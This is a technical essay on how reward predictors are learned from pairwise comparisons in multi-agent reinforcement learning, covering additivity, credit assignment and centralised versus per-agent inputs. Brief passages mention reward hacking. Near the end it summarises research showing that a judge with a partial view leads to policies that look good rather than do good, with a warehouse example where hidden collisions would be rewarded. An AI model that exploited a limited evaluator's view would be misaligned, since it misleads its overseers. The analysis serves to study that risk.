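# Per-agent and centralised reward predictors in preference-based multi-agent reinforcement learning

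## Learning rewards from comparisons when several agents act

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward over time. Usually a programmer writes the reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge instead compares two recorded stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and a model called the reward predictor learns from many such judgements to supply the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. It later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback and played a large part in training language models.

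The right inputs and outputs for a reward predictor are fairly obvious with one agent, but not with several. A predictor can take in one agent's observations and actions or the whole team's, and it can output one reward for the team or a separate reward for each agent. People use the terms "per-agent" and "centralised" for both choices.

### A task that is easy to judge and hard to score

In Cooperative Navigation, also called Spread, three agents move on a plane with three landmarks. They should cover all the landmarks, one agent to each, without colliding. The task belongs to the Multi-Agent Particle Environments, a set of small two-dimensional simulators. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of it to test reward learning from comparisons. Anyone who watches two clips of the task can usually tell which team did better, but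 writing a reward function for it is harder.

Penalising the distance from each landmark to its closest agent pushes the team to spread out, and it works better than two other rewards a designer might try. The first gives one point per covered landmark per time step. Untrained agents move at random and seldom stop on a landmark, so nearly every reward is zero and they have little to learn from. The second rewards each agent for being close to its nearest landmark. Three agents crowded around one landmark then score about as well as three agents on three landmarks, because every agent is close to a landmark in both cases.

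The reward also needs a collision penalty, and the instruction "cover the landmarks without colliding" doesn't specify how large it should be relative to the distance penalties. Suppose a detour around a teammate adds 0.8 in distance penalties. A collision penalty of 0.5 would favour colliding, while a penalty of 1 would favour the detour. With a penalty of 50, agents may learn to stay back from any landmark that has a teammate nearby.

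Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a bare signal of success is too sparse for learning, so designers reshape it to reward behaviour that merely tends to go with success. Agents then find the loopholes, a problem known as reward hacking. Teams make reward design harder. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group in which mobile robots explore terrain while stationary robots guard key locations. Someone has to decide how much exploration is worth how much guarding, and a poor balance makes the design fragile. The paper also mentions qualities such as "fluid teamwork", which people recognise but cannot easily put into a formula.

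### The formal setting

A Markov game is the standard model of several agents acting in one environment. It consists of:

- a set of global states $s$, each a full description of the environment at one moment (in the landmark task, the positions and velocities of all agents and the positions of all landmarks);
- a set of actions for each of $N$ agents, where the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ lists what everyone does at one moment;
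- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ for the next state;
- a reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent $i$.

Each agent tries to maximise its own expected total reward, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agents' rewards may agree, conflict or partly overlap.

Cooperative work mostly uses a special case with an unwieldy name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It differs from the general Markov game in two respects. All agents share one reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$, and no agent need see the global state. Agent $i$ receives a local observation $o_i$, which is some function of $s$, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ has only that to go on. The team looks for policies that together maximise

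$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

Partial observation can be severe. In Reference, another of the particle environments that Zhang and colleagues use, two agents must each reach a target landmark, but at the start each agent knows the other's target and not its own. A recording of one agent alone would show it moving towards a landmark, but not whether that landmark was its target.

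A segment is $H$ consecutive steps from a recording. For a team, it contains every agent's observations and actions, and often the global states. Judges compare segments of equal length.

### From comparisons to rewards

A judge supplies only "this one is better", and the reward predictor has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one segment over another equal the difference between their summed rewards. Write $\hat r$ for the predictor and $R(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ for its total over a segment $\sigma$. Then

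$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^0)} + e^{R(\sigma^1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0))}}.$$

Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the labels. Let $y = 1$ if the judge preferred $\sigma^1$, $y = 0$ if the judge preferred $\sigma^0$, and $y = 0.5$ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss, which training makes as small as possible over all labelled pairs, is

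$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1 - y) \log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)\, \right].$$

For example, a judge might compare two three-step clips of the landmark task. In $\sigma^1$ the agents spread out, and an early version of the predictor returns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. In $\sigma^0$ two agents collide, and it returns 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The totals are 1.6 and 0.6, a difference of 1, so the model gives $\sigma^1$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ of being preferred. If the judge prefers $\sigma^1$, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the judge prefers $\sigma^0$, the loss is about 1.31.

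Even with a label that agrees, there is room for improvement. The slope of the loss is $-0.27$ with respect to each output on $\sigma^1$ and $+0.27$ with respect to each output on $\sigma^0$. A correction of half that size adds about 0.13 to each number in the first clip and takes about 0.13 from each in the second. The difference grows from 1 to 1.81, the probability rises to 0.86, and the loss falls to 0.15. (In a real network the correction goes to the weights, so the outputs shift less evenly.)

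All three outputs in a clip receive the same gradient, even if the agents did nothing of note until the last step. Zhang and colleagues point out that the loss is the same whether the predictor spreads a reward across the clip or assigns it all to the final step. Likewise, if the total is a sum with one term per agent, a label for the whole team gives every agent's term the same gradient, including the term for an agent that did nothing throughout. The predictor can learn to separate the contributions of different steps or agents only from many varied comparisons.

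The numbers also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every output raises both totals by 30 but leaves every probability unchanged. Their scale does matter, because doubling all six outputs would raise the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. A larger scale therefore describes a more consistent judge.

This construction assumes that judges compare clips by the sum of rewards within each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people often do not. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits, while another shows the car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the coming crash lies outside the recording, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

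Knox and colleagues propose that preferences follow regret rather than summed reward. Regret measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones. In a grid-world task with a single agent, their regret model predicted human preferences better than summed reward did. I know of no reason why this would be different for teams of agents.

If the landmark team loses one point per step until it covers every landmark, a clip of agents approaching their landmarks has the same total reward as a clip of agents drifting away, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. Mu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues still build on summed reward, and most of what follows assumes it too.

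### What the predictor sees, what it outputs, what the labels judge

"Per-agent" can describe a predictor's input, its output, or the labels behind it, and so can "centralised". The three are separate decisions. Four forms cover most of the combinations of input and output:

| Form | Input | Output | In the landmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_i(o_i, a_i)$ | agent $i$'s own observation and action | one number for agent $i$ | can reward closeness to a visible landmark; has no information about a teammate out of view |
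| $r_i(s, a_i)$ | global state and agent $i$'s action | one number for agent $i$ | can register that a teammate already sits on the landmark, but not which way that teammate is steering now |
| $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ | global state and joint action | one number for agent $i$ | can penalise agent $i$ alone for cutting across a teammate's path |
| $r(s, \mathbf{a})$ | global state and joint action | one number for the team | can penalise the collision, with no indication of who caused it |

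The top row is a local predictor, and the bottom two are centralised. The form $r_i(s, a_i)$ falls between these two types. Summing the agent rewards gives a team reward, which is additive if each term depends on only one agent.

A team label records which of two segments was better for the team as a whole, and an agent label records which segment a particular agent did better in. The two can disagree. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a three-agent team in which the third agent performs better in the segment that the team label marks as worse. In principle, either kind of label can be used to train any of the four forms. To use team labels with agent rewards, one sums or averages the rewards over the agents before applying the Bradley–Terry formula.

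Published systems mix these freely. Mu and colleagues give each agent its own teacher and its own reward model, which sounds as per-agent as a method can be. Yet each of those models reads the global state and the joint action, on the grounds that an agent's contribution depends on the context, and the training algorithm then receives the sum. Kou and colleagues do nearly the reverse. They score each agent from its own observation and action, and train the score on team labels and agent labels together. (They use the scores to weight a direct update of the policies, so these are not rewards in the strict sense.)

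A paper's notation does not always show what a reward predictor takes as input, so a reader has to check the implementation. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ in their theory but define it on the pair $(s, a_i)$ in their practical method. Their network has embedding layers for actions and observations, so the $s$ in the practical method may stand for what one agent observes.

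Sharing weights is different from sharing inputs. Kou and colleagues apply one scoring function to every agent, so all agents use the same weights, but each evaluation reads only one agent's data. This gives the network more examples to learn from, and the number of parameters need not grow with the team. Unless the input includes the agent's role, however, two agents with the same observation and action always get the same score, which is wrong if one is a scout and the other a guard. Mu and colleagues instead use separate models that all read the same global information.

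### Why a predictor may see more than the policies do

A centralised predictor can be used even for robots that will have to act on their own cameras, because rewards are needed only during training. This is an instance of centralised training with decentralised execution, the usual arrangement for Dec-POMDPs. The learning algorithm may use the global state and the joint action, which a simulator or a complete log can supply, while each deployed policy chooses actions from its own observation $o_i$ alone.

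However, the extra information does not automatically reach the policies. Suppose a centralised predictor gives an agent $+1$ for moving to a free landmark and $-1$ for moving to an occupied one, but the agent cannot see whether the landmark is free. If it is free half the time, the average reward for the move is zero. The predictor distinguishes the two cases correctly, but the policy cannot act on the distinction unless something else in the agent's observation indicates whether the landmark is free.

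A centralised reward predictor scores only the present step, whereas a centralised critic estimates value, the total discounted future reward that the team or an agent can expect from the present situation. If the agents are two steps away from a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a correct reward predictor returns 0 now and a correct critic returns $0.9^2 = 0.81$. In preference-based training, the critic learns from the predictor's outputs. More practice in the environment can correct a bad critic, but correcting a bad predictor requires more or better labels, because the predictor itself scores that practice.

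A system can use a local predictor for rewards and a centralised critic, with access to every agent's actions, to stabilise learning. Calling such a system "centralised" does not specify which kind of reward predictor it uses.

### Where the labels come from

The method was meant for human judges, but the human data of Knox and colleagues come from a task with one agent. Teams are harder to watch than single agents. In team battle games, for example, a judge has to weigh attackers, defenders and supporters at once, and Mu and colleagues expect this overload to cause errors. They propose giving each agent its own teacher, which could also be an automated script or a heuristic rule.

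Scripted teachers are common in experiments because they are cheap and the researcher knows the right answer. Zhang and colleagues train expert agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, keep earlier checkpoints as weaker "rookie" agents, and record both. They then simulate preferences by applying the Bradley–Terry model to standardised returns (total rewards on a common scale).

The experimenter's choice of how to scale returns determines how noisy the simulated judge is. If two recordings have returns of $-20$ and $-24$, a judge that uses the raw returns picks the better one 98% of the time. If the returns are standardised and their standard deviation in the dataset is 4, the difference becomes 1 and the figure drops to 73%. The labels also follow exactly the model that the predictor assumes, so good results show that the learning procedure works under favourable conditions, but not how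 well it would work with the people that Knox and colleagues describe. Scripted agent labels are also somewhat circular, because producing them requires already having a rule for what each agent should do.

Language models are a third source of comparisons. Kou and colleagues describe an earlier method, DPM, that has GPT-4o rank the agents' actions at every time step. They object that it needs a detailed written description of each environment and a very large number of rankings. The quality of the text a language model receives also limits how well it can judge a game state, so writing the description becomes part of designing the reward.

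### An earlier comparison, from imitation learning

The question of whether agents should share a reward function predates preference learning for teams. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) uses expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. Its method, MAGAIL, trains classifiers to distinguish the agents' behaviour from the experts', and rewards each agent for behaviour that its classifier classifies as an expert's. In the "centralised" version, all agents share one reward function, while in the "decentralised" version each agent has its own, defined on its own observations and actions. Both versions use a centralised critic, a value baseline that takes the other agents' actions as input.

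On Cooperative Navigation, where the experts scored $-13.50$ and random agents $-128.13$, the centralised version did slightly better than the per-agent one. It scored $-46.66$ against $-50.00$ with 100 demonstrations, and $-15.30$ against $-15.55$ with 400. Song and colleagues attribute this to its better prior, since the agents in this task share a goal. The gap is small relative to the noise. With 100 demonstrations, they report standard deviations of about 20 over 100 episodes, so the difference of 3.3 has a standard error of nearly 3.

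The order was reversed in two competitive tasks. Against the same cloned opponents, the decentralised version scored $-85.00$ to the centralised version's $-91.36$ in Predator-Prey, and 28.73 to 26.61 in Keep-Away, again with wide spreads. One would expect this if a single reward function has to serve agents with opposed aims. But the versions differ both in the reward function's inputs and in whether the agents share it, so we can't tell from the scores which of these differences was responsible.

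## Predictors that see one agent at a time

The simplest way to train local predictors on team labels is to add up their scores:

$$\hat r(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat r_i(o_i, a_i).$$

Kou and colleagues list four architectures for such a predictor, three of which average the agents' scores. Averaging differs from adding only by a factor of $N$. Zhang and colleagues likewise add up the agents' standardised scores and train policies on the sum. Both methods assume that the team reward is a sum of single-agent terms, and the predictor cannot represent any other kind of reward.

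For ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, where the reward is known, *Locality Matters* (2021) explicitly makes the same assumption that each reward term depends on one agent's local state and action. It also points out that any team reward can be decomposed if the terms may depend on the full state and the joint action, because agent 1 can receive the whole reward and every other agent zero. The restriction therefore comes from the narrow input of each term, not from adding the terms. Mu and colleagues add up the outputs of centralised predictors, so their sum can represent any team reward, although the sum alone does not determine how credit is divided among the agents.

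### A test for additivity

Fix the state and take two agents. Agent 1 chooses $a$ or $a'$, and agent 2 chooses $b$ or $b'$. If $r(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)$, switching agent 1 from $a'$ to $a$ changes the reward by $f(a) - f(a')$, whatever agent 2 does. The difference between the change at $b$ and the change at $b'$ is

$$\Delta = [r(a,b) - r(a',b)] - [r(a,b') - r(a',b')] = r(a,b) + r(a',b') - r(a,b') - r(a',b),$$

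and for an additive reward it must be zero.

The converse also holds. Suppose $\Delta = 0$ for every choice of actions, and pick any reference actions $a_0$ and $b_0$. Setting $a' = a_0$ and $b' = b_0$ gives

$$r(a,b) = r(a,b_0) + [r(a_0,b) - r(a_0,b_0)].$$

The first term depends only on $a$ and the bracket only on $b$, so the reward is additive. In a larger team, the reward is additive only if the test gives zero for every pair of agents, with the others' actions held fixed.

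Long before reward learning, utility theorists asked when the value of something with several attributes, such as a job with a salary and a holiday allowance, is the sum of a value for each attribute. In 1965 Peter Fishburn answered with a condition on gambles, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. He observed that most procedures for rating people and products depend on additivity, often implicitly. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later gave a definition, repeated in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013), that calls attributes additively independent if preferences over gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, and not on which levels of different attributes occur together. This condition holds exactly when the utility is a sum of one term per attribute.

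For two attributes, consider a lottery with equal chances of $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$, and another with equal chances of $(a,b')$ and $(a',b)$. Each level of each attribute has a 50% chance in both lotteries. The lotteries' expected utilities differ by $\Delta/2$. This difference is zero for a person with additive utility, who must therefore be indifferent between the lotteries.

Segments can replace lotteries. Suppose the agents play $(a,b)$ and then $(a',b')$ in one two-step clip, and $(a,b')$ and then $(a',b)$ in another. If the state stays the same throughout, the Bradley–Terry log-odds of preferring the first clip are $\Delta$. A designer can test for additivity by showing a judge such pairs, without knowing the reward. Each agent takes each action equally often in both clips, so a consistent preference for one clip is evidence of an interaction.

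An additive fit can still rank outcomes correctly when $\Delta$ is nonzero. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) describes a person who assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. Here $\Delta = 5 + 0 - 2 - 1 = 2$, so the utility isn't additive. But this person prefers health at either level of wealth, and wealth at either level of health. The least-squares additive fit, with all four cases weighted equally, gives 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and $-0.5$. Every value is off by 0.5, but the ranking is still correct.

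With equal weights, an additive fit assigns an agent the effect of its action averaged over the teammate's possible actions. The true effect is $\Delta/2$ above that average in one case and $\Delta/2$ below it in the other. For example, health is worth 3 on average, but 4 or 2 depending on wealth. The agent's better action depends on the teammate's action only if $\Delta/2$ is larger in magnitude than the average effect.

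### Two levers

Two agents each choose a left or a right lever. The team earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The test gives $1 + 1 - 0 - 0 = 2$, as in the health and wealth example, but the average effect of either lever is now zero.

A match is worth 1 more than a mismatch, so a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the match about 73% of the time. For an additive predictor, only two quantities matter in this game: $x$, the extra reward agent 1 gets for choosing left instead of right, and $y$, the same for agent 2. Suppose the data compare every pair of joint actions equally often.

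- When agent 2 plays left in both clips, 73% of labels favour left for agent 1. When agent 2 plays right in both, 73% favour right. The predicted probability depends only on $x$ in both cases, and the two gradients cancel at $x = 0$.
- The same argument with the agents exchanged gives $y = 0$.
- Between two matches, or between two mismatches, the judge has no preference, and $x = y = 0$ fits that exactly.

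The loss is convex in $x$ and $y$, so this is the best additive fit. The predictor returns a constant and gives each clip a 50% chance of being better than the one it is compared with. More labels won't change that, and a constant reward gives the policies no training signal.

The failure is easy to miss in a training log. On comparisons of a match with a mismatch, the constant predictor's average loss is 0.69, but even a perfect predictor's would be 0.58 because the judge is noisy. A designer could attribute the difference to careless labelling.

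Local inputs would be enough here if the predictors' outputs were combined in some way other than adding them. For example, let $f$ and $g$ be $+1$ for left and $-1$ for right. Then $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 f(a)\,g(b)$ equals the reward. Utility theory also has a multiplicative form, but it requires that the ranking of one attribute's levels not depend on the other attributes. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) calls this a strong condition that does not always hold in practice. It fails for the levers, because agent 1's better lever depends on which one agent 2 chooses. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead combines the agents' data with a transformer, a network that can learn such dependencies. This is the fourth architecture on Kou and colleagues' list.

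### How teammates' habits enter an agent's reward

Recorded behaviour is rarely as balanced as in the lever calculation. Suppose agent 2 plays left 90% of the time, independently of agent 1, who plays both levers equally often. Agent 1 then earns 0.9 on average with the left lever and 0.1 with the right. Agent 2 earns 0.5 on average with either lever.

The least-squares additive fit gives agent 1 a reward 0.8 higher for left than for right and gives agent 2 the same reward for both. Training on one-step comparisons from these data gives agent 1 nearly the same gap, about 0.78. The least-squares fit also looks fairly good, because it accounts for 64% of the variance in the team reward.

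The left lever is no better than the right one. The predictor scores it 0.8 higher only because agent 2 usually plays left. If agent 2 switches to playing right 90% of the time, agent 1's left lever earns 0.1 on average, but the predictor still returns 0.9 for it.

Agent 2 may well change, because training usually updates all the policies together. Agent 1 soon learns to play left every time, but agent 2 gets the same reward for both levers, so it has no incentive to keep its habit. With the same predictor, how often the team matches depends on how agent 2's policy starts. If it starts random and stays random, the team matches half the time, no better than before training. The team matches 90% of the time if agent 2 starts by imitating the recordings and doesn't drift.

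Keeping the policies close to the recorded behaviour is therefore one defence. Zhang and colleagues do this for a more general reason, to limit errors on behaviour that the data don't cover. They train an imitation model on the recordings and penalise joint actions to which it assigns a low probability. In Overcooked, where two agents prepare food in a grid-world kitchen, the trained agents scored 0 without the penalty and 239 with a penalty coefficient of 10. The experiment doesn't separate errors caused by teammates' habits from other errors. It is also unclear how much the learned reward contributed, because the penalty pulled the policies so strongly towards the recordings.

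A predictor can also learn to recognise good teams easily by their habits, and reward those habits instead of what they achieve. Zhang and colleagues note that expert agents often follow a fixed pattern of collaboration, such as particular moves or messages, from the start of a recording. A local predictor can learn to reward this pattern as well as any other predictor can, because each agent's part of it appears in that agent's own data.

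### What the agent cannot see

If two states look the same to an agent, a local predictor has to give the agent's action the same reward in both. The least-squares value is the average of the true rewards, weighted by how often each state occurs in the data. (Bradley–Terry training gives something close to this average.)

Suppose an agent in the landmark task can see only a short distance and heads for a landmark. In 80% of the recordings the landmark is free, and the move is worth 1. In the other 20% a hidden teammate is already there, and the collision makes the move worth $-3$. The predictor returns the average, $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, every time, which is too low for the safe moves and far too high for the collisions.

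This may not harm the decision to move as long as the frequencies stay the same, because the policy doesn't observe the difference either. But it can harm earlier decisions. Suppose the agent could have kept the teammate away by signalling a few steps earlier. The move would then be worth 1, but the predictor would still return 0.2. Training would give the signal no credit unless another agent's term reflected the difference.

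Fishburn (1977), in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, warned of a similar loss in utility theory. Describing things by a list of attributes assumes that any two things with the same description are equally valuable. He thought this assumption "should not be taken lightly" because the description may leave out aspects of the whole.

A predictor that reads the agent's history can sometimes tell the cases apart. If the agent saw its teammate stop on the landmark before turning away, a record of the last twenty steps shows that the landmark is occupied. The record doesn't help if the teammate was never in view or may have moved since. In general, the predictor no longer has to average over the cases if the history determines everything that affects the reward. The policy also needs a memory to use the distinction.

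Including teammates in each agent's observation solves the problem when the reward depends on where the teammates are, but not when it depends on what they choose at the same moment. Even if the two agents at the levers could see each other perfectly, a local predictor would still fail, because neither agent's observation includes the other's current choice.

The Reference task, in which each agent knows only the other's target, combines both difficulties. Suppose neither agent can see the other. Agent 1's observation contains its own position, and agent 2's contains the landmark that agent 1 should reach. The reward depends on whether the position matches the landmark, so the task has the same structure as the lever game, with three landmarks in place of two levers. A sum of local predictors can express the reward only if agent 2's messages bring the target into agent 1's data. Zhang and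 colleagues show a recording from this task on which their predictor, trained on varied data, follows the true reward closely. The predictor must have received the target either through messages or because its input covered more than one agent's view.

When observations overlap, the requirement on the reward is weaker. Let $Z$ be what both agents see, $X$ what only agent 1 sees or does, and $Y$ what only agent 2 sees or does. Bacchus and Grove state that a utility has the form $f(X,Z) + g(Z,Y)$ exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are additively independent for every fixed value of $Z$. For example, suppose the colour of a light visible to both agents indicates the correct lever, and the reward is half a point for each agent who pulls that lever. For any given colour, $\Delta$ is zero, and two local predictors that both see the light can represent the reward exactly. If agent 2 can't see the light, its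 predictor has to average over the colours.

A designer can widen the observations until every agent sees everything, including the joint action. The sum then no longer limits which rewards the predictor can represent, but it also stops tying credit to the agent that earned it, which was the restriction's main benefit.

### What the restriction buys

Suppose the reward really is additive and a judge compares single steps in the same state. The log-odds of preferring $(a,b)$ to $(a',b')$ are then

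$$[f(a) - f(a')] + [g(b) - g(b')].$$

If the agents' actions vary independently in the data, so that all combinations occur, some comparisons change only agent 1's action. With enough labels, the log-odds in these comparisons give $f(a) - f(a')$. Comparing every action of agent 1 with a reference action determines $f$ up to a constant, and the same procedure determines $g$ up to a constant. So team labels alone can determine how much better one of an agent's actions is than another.

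The constants remain arbitrary, because adding 5 to every value of $f$ and subtracting 5 from every value of $g$ changes no prediction. We can therefore reasonably conclude that agent 1 did better with $a$ than with $a'$, but a higher number for agent 1 than for agent 2 doesn't show that agent 1 contributed more.

With longer segments, a label depends only on total reward, so the data must also vary in how often each agent takes each action, again independently of the other agents. Even a very large dataset can lack this variation. Suppose each agent is either skilled or unskilled throughout a recording, and skill adds 3 to the total reward for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. Another explanation is that skill adds 2 for each agent, which gives the same total when both are skilled.

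| Comparison | True contributions, 3 and 1 | Rival explanation, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both skilled against both unskilled | log-odds 4, preferred 98% of the time | log-odds 4, preferred 98% of the time |
| only agent 1 skilled against only agent 2 skilled | log-odds 2, preferred 88% of the time | log-odds 0, preferred 50% of the time |

If the two agents are always skilled together or unskilled together, the second row never occurs, and no number of labels can separate the two explanations. Contributions of 5 and $-1$ would fit just as well, even though they imply that the second agent's skilled routine harms the team. Gradient descent that starts both terms at zero ends at 2 and 2, because a team label gives every agent's term the same gradient. The equal split is therefore a result of the starting point and is not evidence that the agents contribute equally.

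Zhang and colleagues use a matrix in their theory that makes the gap visible. For every compared pair, take the difference between the two segments' feature vectors, multiply it by its own transpose, and add up the results. Here the features can be 1 or 0 for each agent's skill. If the agents are always skilled or unskilled together, every informative difference is $(1,1)$ or its negative, and $n$ such comparisons add up to

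$$n\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is zero in the direction $(1,-1)$, which is the direction from contributions of 2 and 2 to contributions of 3 and 1.

Occasional recordings in which the agents' skill levels differ are enough in principle to learn how to divide the credit, but learning is slow when they are rare. If each agent is skilled half the time and their skill levels agree in 95% of recordings, fewer than one random comparison in ten contains any information about the division.

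One of Zhang and colleagues' datasets comes close to this situation. Three quarters of its recordings show teams of experts, and the rest show teams that act at random. In Overcooked, policies trained on this dataset scored 35, compared with 222 for policies trained on a dataset that also included teams with a single weaker member. In Reference, the two datasets gave the same score. The policies learned from the same recordings as the predictor, so better credit assignment may explain only part of the gap in Overcooked.

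Kou and colleagues see teams of mixed skill as a difficulty because a good agent on a losing team gets a bad label. This is true of any single comparison, but over many comparisons an additive predictor can identify the good agents because the teams are mixed. Their concern is most serious when labels are few or when interactions in the reward obscure each agent's contribution.

### Where additivity is a fair approximation

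Additivity is a reasonable assumption when each agent has its own part of the job and the parts rarely affect each other. Robots that clean separate rooms are one example. Rules about an agent's own conduct, such as limits on its speed or on where it may go, are another. Collisions, joint lifting and redundant effort are different, because the effect of one agent's action depends on whether another agent does the same. The following small examples use the additive fit with all joint actions equally common:

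| Situation | Both act | One acts | Neither acts | $\Delta$ | What the additive fit favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint lifting: 1 if both lift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | both lift, which is best |
| Redundant effort: 1 if anyone does the job, minus 0.3 per worker | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | $-1$ | both work, and the team gets 0.4 instead of 0.7 |
| Narrow passage: 1 per agent that enters, minus 5 for a collision | $-3$ | 1 | 0 | $-5$ | both wait, and the team gets 0 instead of 1 |

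The additive fit handles joint lifting well because lifting never makes things worse, though it still rewards an agent for lifting alone, which achieves nothing. In the other two cases, the agents do best by taking different actions, and the additive fit cannot represent "enter unless your teammate does".

The action that the fitted predictor favours in the narrow passage also depends on the data. If each agent entered only 10% of the time in the recordings, collisions would be rare. Entering would earn 0.6 on average and waiting 0.1, so agents trained on the predictor would both enter and the team would get $-3$. The landmark task also has collisions, yet Zhang and colleagues' summed predictor led to scores of about $-21$ with every dataset they tried. That would make sense if the reward in that task depends mostly on distances to the landmarks and collisions change it only slightly.

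*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly compares individual and shared criteria in a simulation of five unmanned boats defending an area against five attackers. A scripted teacher, whose code ChatGPT wrote, judged the defenders by one of three criteria. With team labels, the reward model predicted preferences with 99.9% accuracy when the boats had to stay inside a set area. Accuracy fell to 80.6% when they had to avoid dangerously crossing each other's paths, and to 84.0% when each had to take on a different attacker.

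This model takes the tracks of all the boats as input, so missing information cannot explain the drop. Even with all the tracks, it evidently learns interactions less well from team labels. A local predictor would have to learn from the same labels with less information, and how much less depends on the criterion. Each boat detects the positions and headings of others within 1.5 km, so its own observation would include a dangerous crossing nearby, but often not how the attackers are divided among the defenders. Defenders start 200 m from the centre and attackers 1.65 to 1.9 km from it. They are therefore 1.45 to 2.1 km apart, and most attackers start outside a defender's detection range.

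## Predictors that see the whole team

A centralised predictor can learn the lever game because it can give each of the four joint actions its own reward. Training separates the predicted rewards for a match and a mismatch until they differ by 1. The predictor can also represent "enter the passage unless your teammate does". A team reward is by definition a function of the global state and the joint action, so a flexible enough predictor with those inputs can represent any such reward.

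The predictor must still be able to represent the interaction between its inputs. If $x_i = 1$ when agent $i$ chooses the left lever and $x_i = -1$ when it chooses the right, a linear model computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, which is additive and fails just as two local predictors do. A neural network needs only two hidden units, one computing $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and the other $\max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$. Half their sum is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Learning an interaction can still be harder than representing it, as Kim and colleagues found with the unmanned boats.

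### The joint behaviour it needs to see

Suppose the recordings contain left-left, left-right and right-left, but never right-right. An additive predictor has to fill the gap with

$$r(R,R) = r(L,R) + r(R,L) - r(L,L) = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1.$$

This is wrong for the levers, but it would be correct if the reward were additive. A centralised predictor has no such rule. Its output for right-right depends on its architecture, its initial weights and its training on other joint actions. The interaction $\Delta$ depends on the rewards for all four joint actions, so data that lack one of them can't determine it.

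The comparisons must also connect the joint actions to each other. If the judge compares matching joint actions only with other matching ones, and mismatched only with mismatched, either label is equally likely in every comparison, and a constant reward predicts those odds exactly. Four joint actions in the same state need at least three different pairings to link them all.

Recordings of good teams provide little of this variety, because good teams seldom do the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that recordings of one good joint policy are not enough to find an equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve on by changing only its own behaviour. They emphasise unilateral data, in which one agent departs from the joint policy while the others keep to it. If the joint policy is left-left, the unilateral data are right-left and left-right. These data show that neither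 agent gains by switching alone, but they don't show what would happen if both switched, so a team with only these data would have no evidence if right-right were worth 2.

### What the judge saw

The labels depend on what the judge saw, which may be more or less than the predictor receives.

Even a global state can leave out something the judge relied on. Suppose two robots can either throw a crate to each other or pass it by hand. Throwing saves time and is worth 1 more than passing if the crate holds clothes, but 4 less if it holds glass. The judge can read the crate's label, but the log records only positions and actions. If 70% of crates hold clothes, throwing is worth $0.7 - 1.2 = -0.5$ on average relative to passing, so a team that can't tell the crates apart shouldn't throw.

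The predictor instead learns to favour throwing. When each comparison shows the same crate thrown in one clip and passed in the other, the judge prefers the throw 73% of the time for clothes and 2% of the time for glass, or about 52% overall. The best fit therefore gives throwing a reward 0.07 higher than passing. The strong preference for passing glass counts for too little because a label records only which clip was better, and the judge can't prefer passing more than 100% of the time, however bad the breakage.

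The opposite mismatch occurs when the predictor receives facts the judge never saw. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for a single agent. They assume the judge uses a partial view to form a belief about what happened, and prefers the recording with the higher expected return under that belief. If comparisons are unlimited and the state fully determines the observations, ordinary preference learning recovers the return the judge expected, so a policy that maximises this return makes recordings look as good as possible to the judge.

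Suppose a team of robots carries goods from a storeroom to a loading bay, and the judge's camera shows only the bay. A careful delivery is worth 5 and a fast one 6. Careful teams never collide, but fast teams collide in the storeroom on half their trips, and each collision subtracts 4. The judge assumes that one trip in ten involves a collision, whatever the speed.

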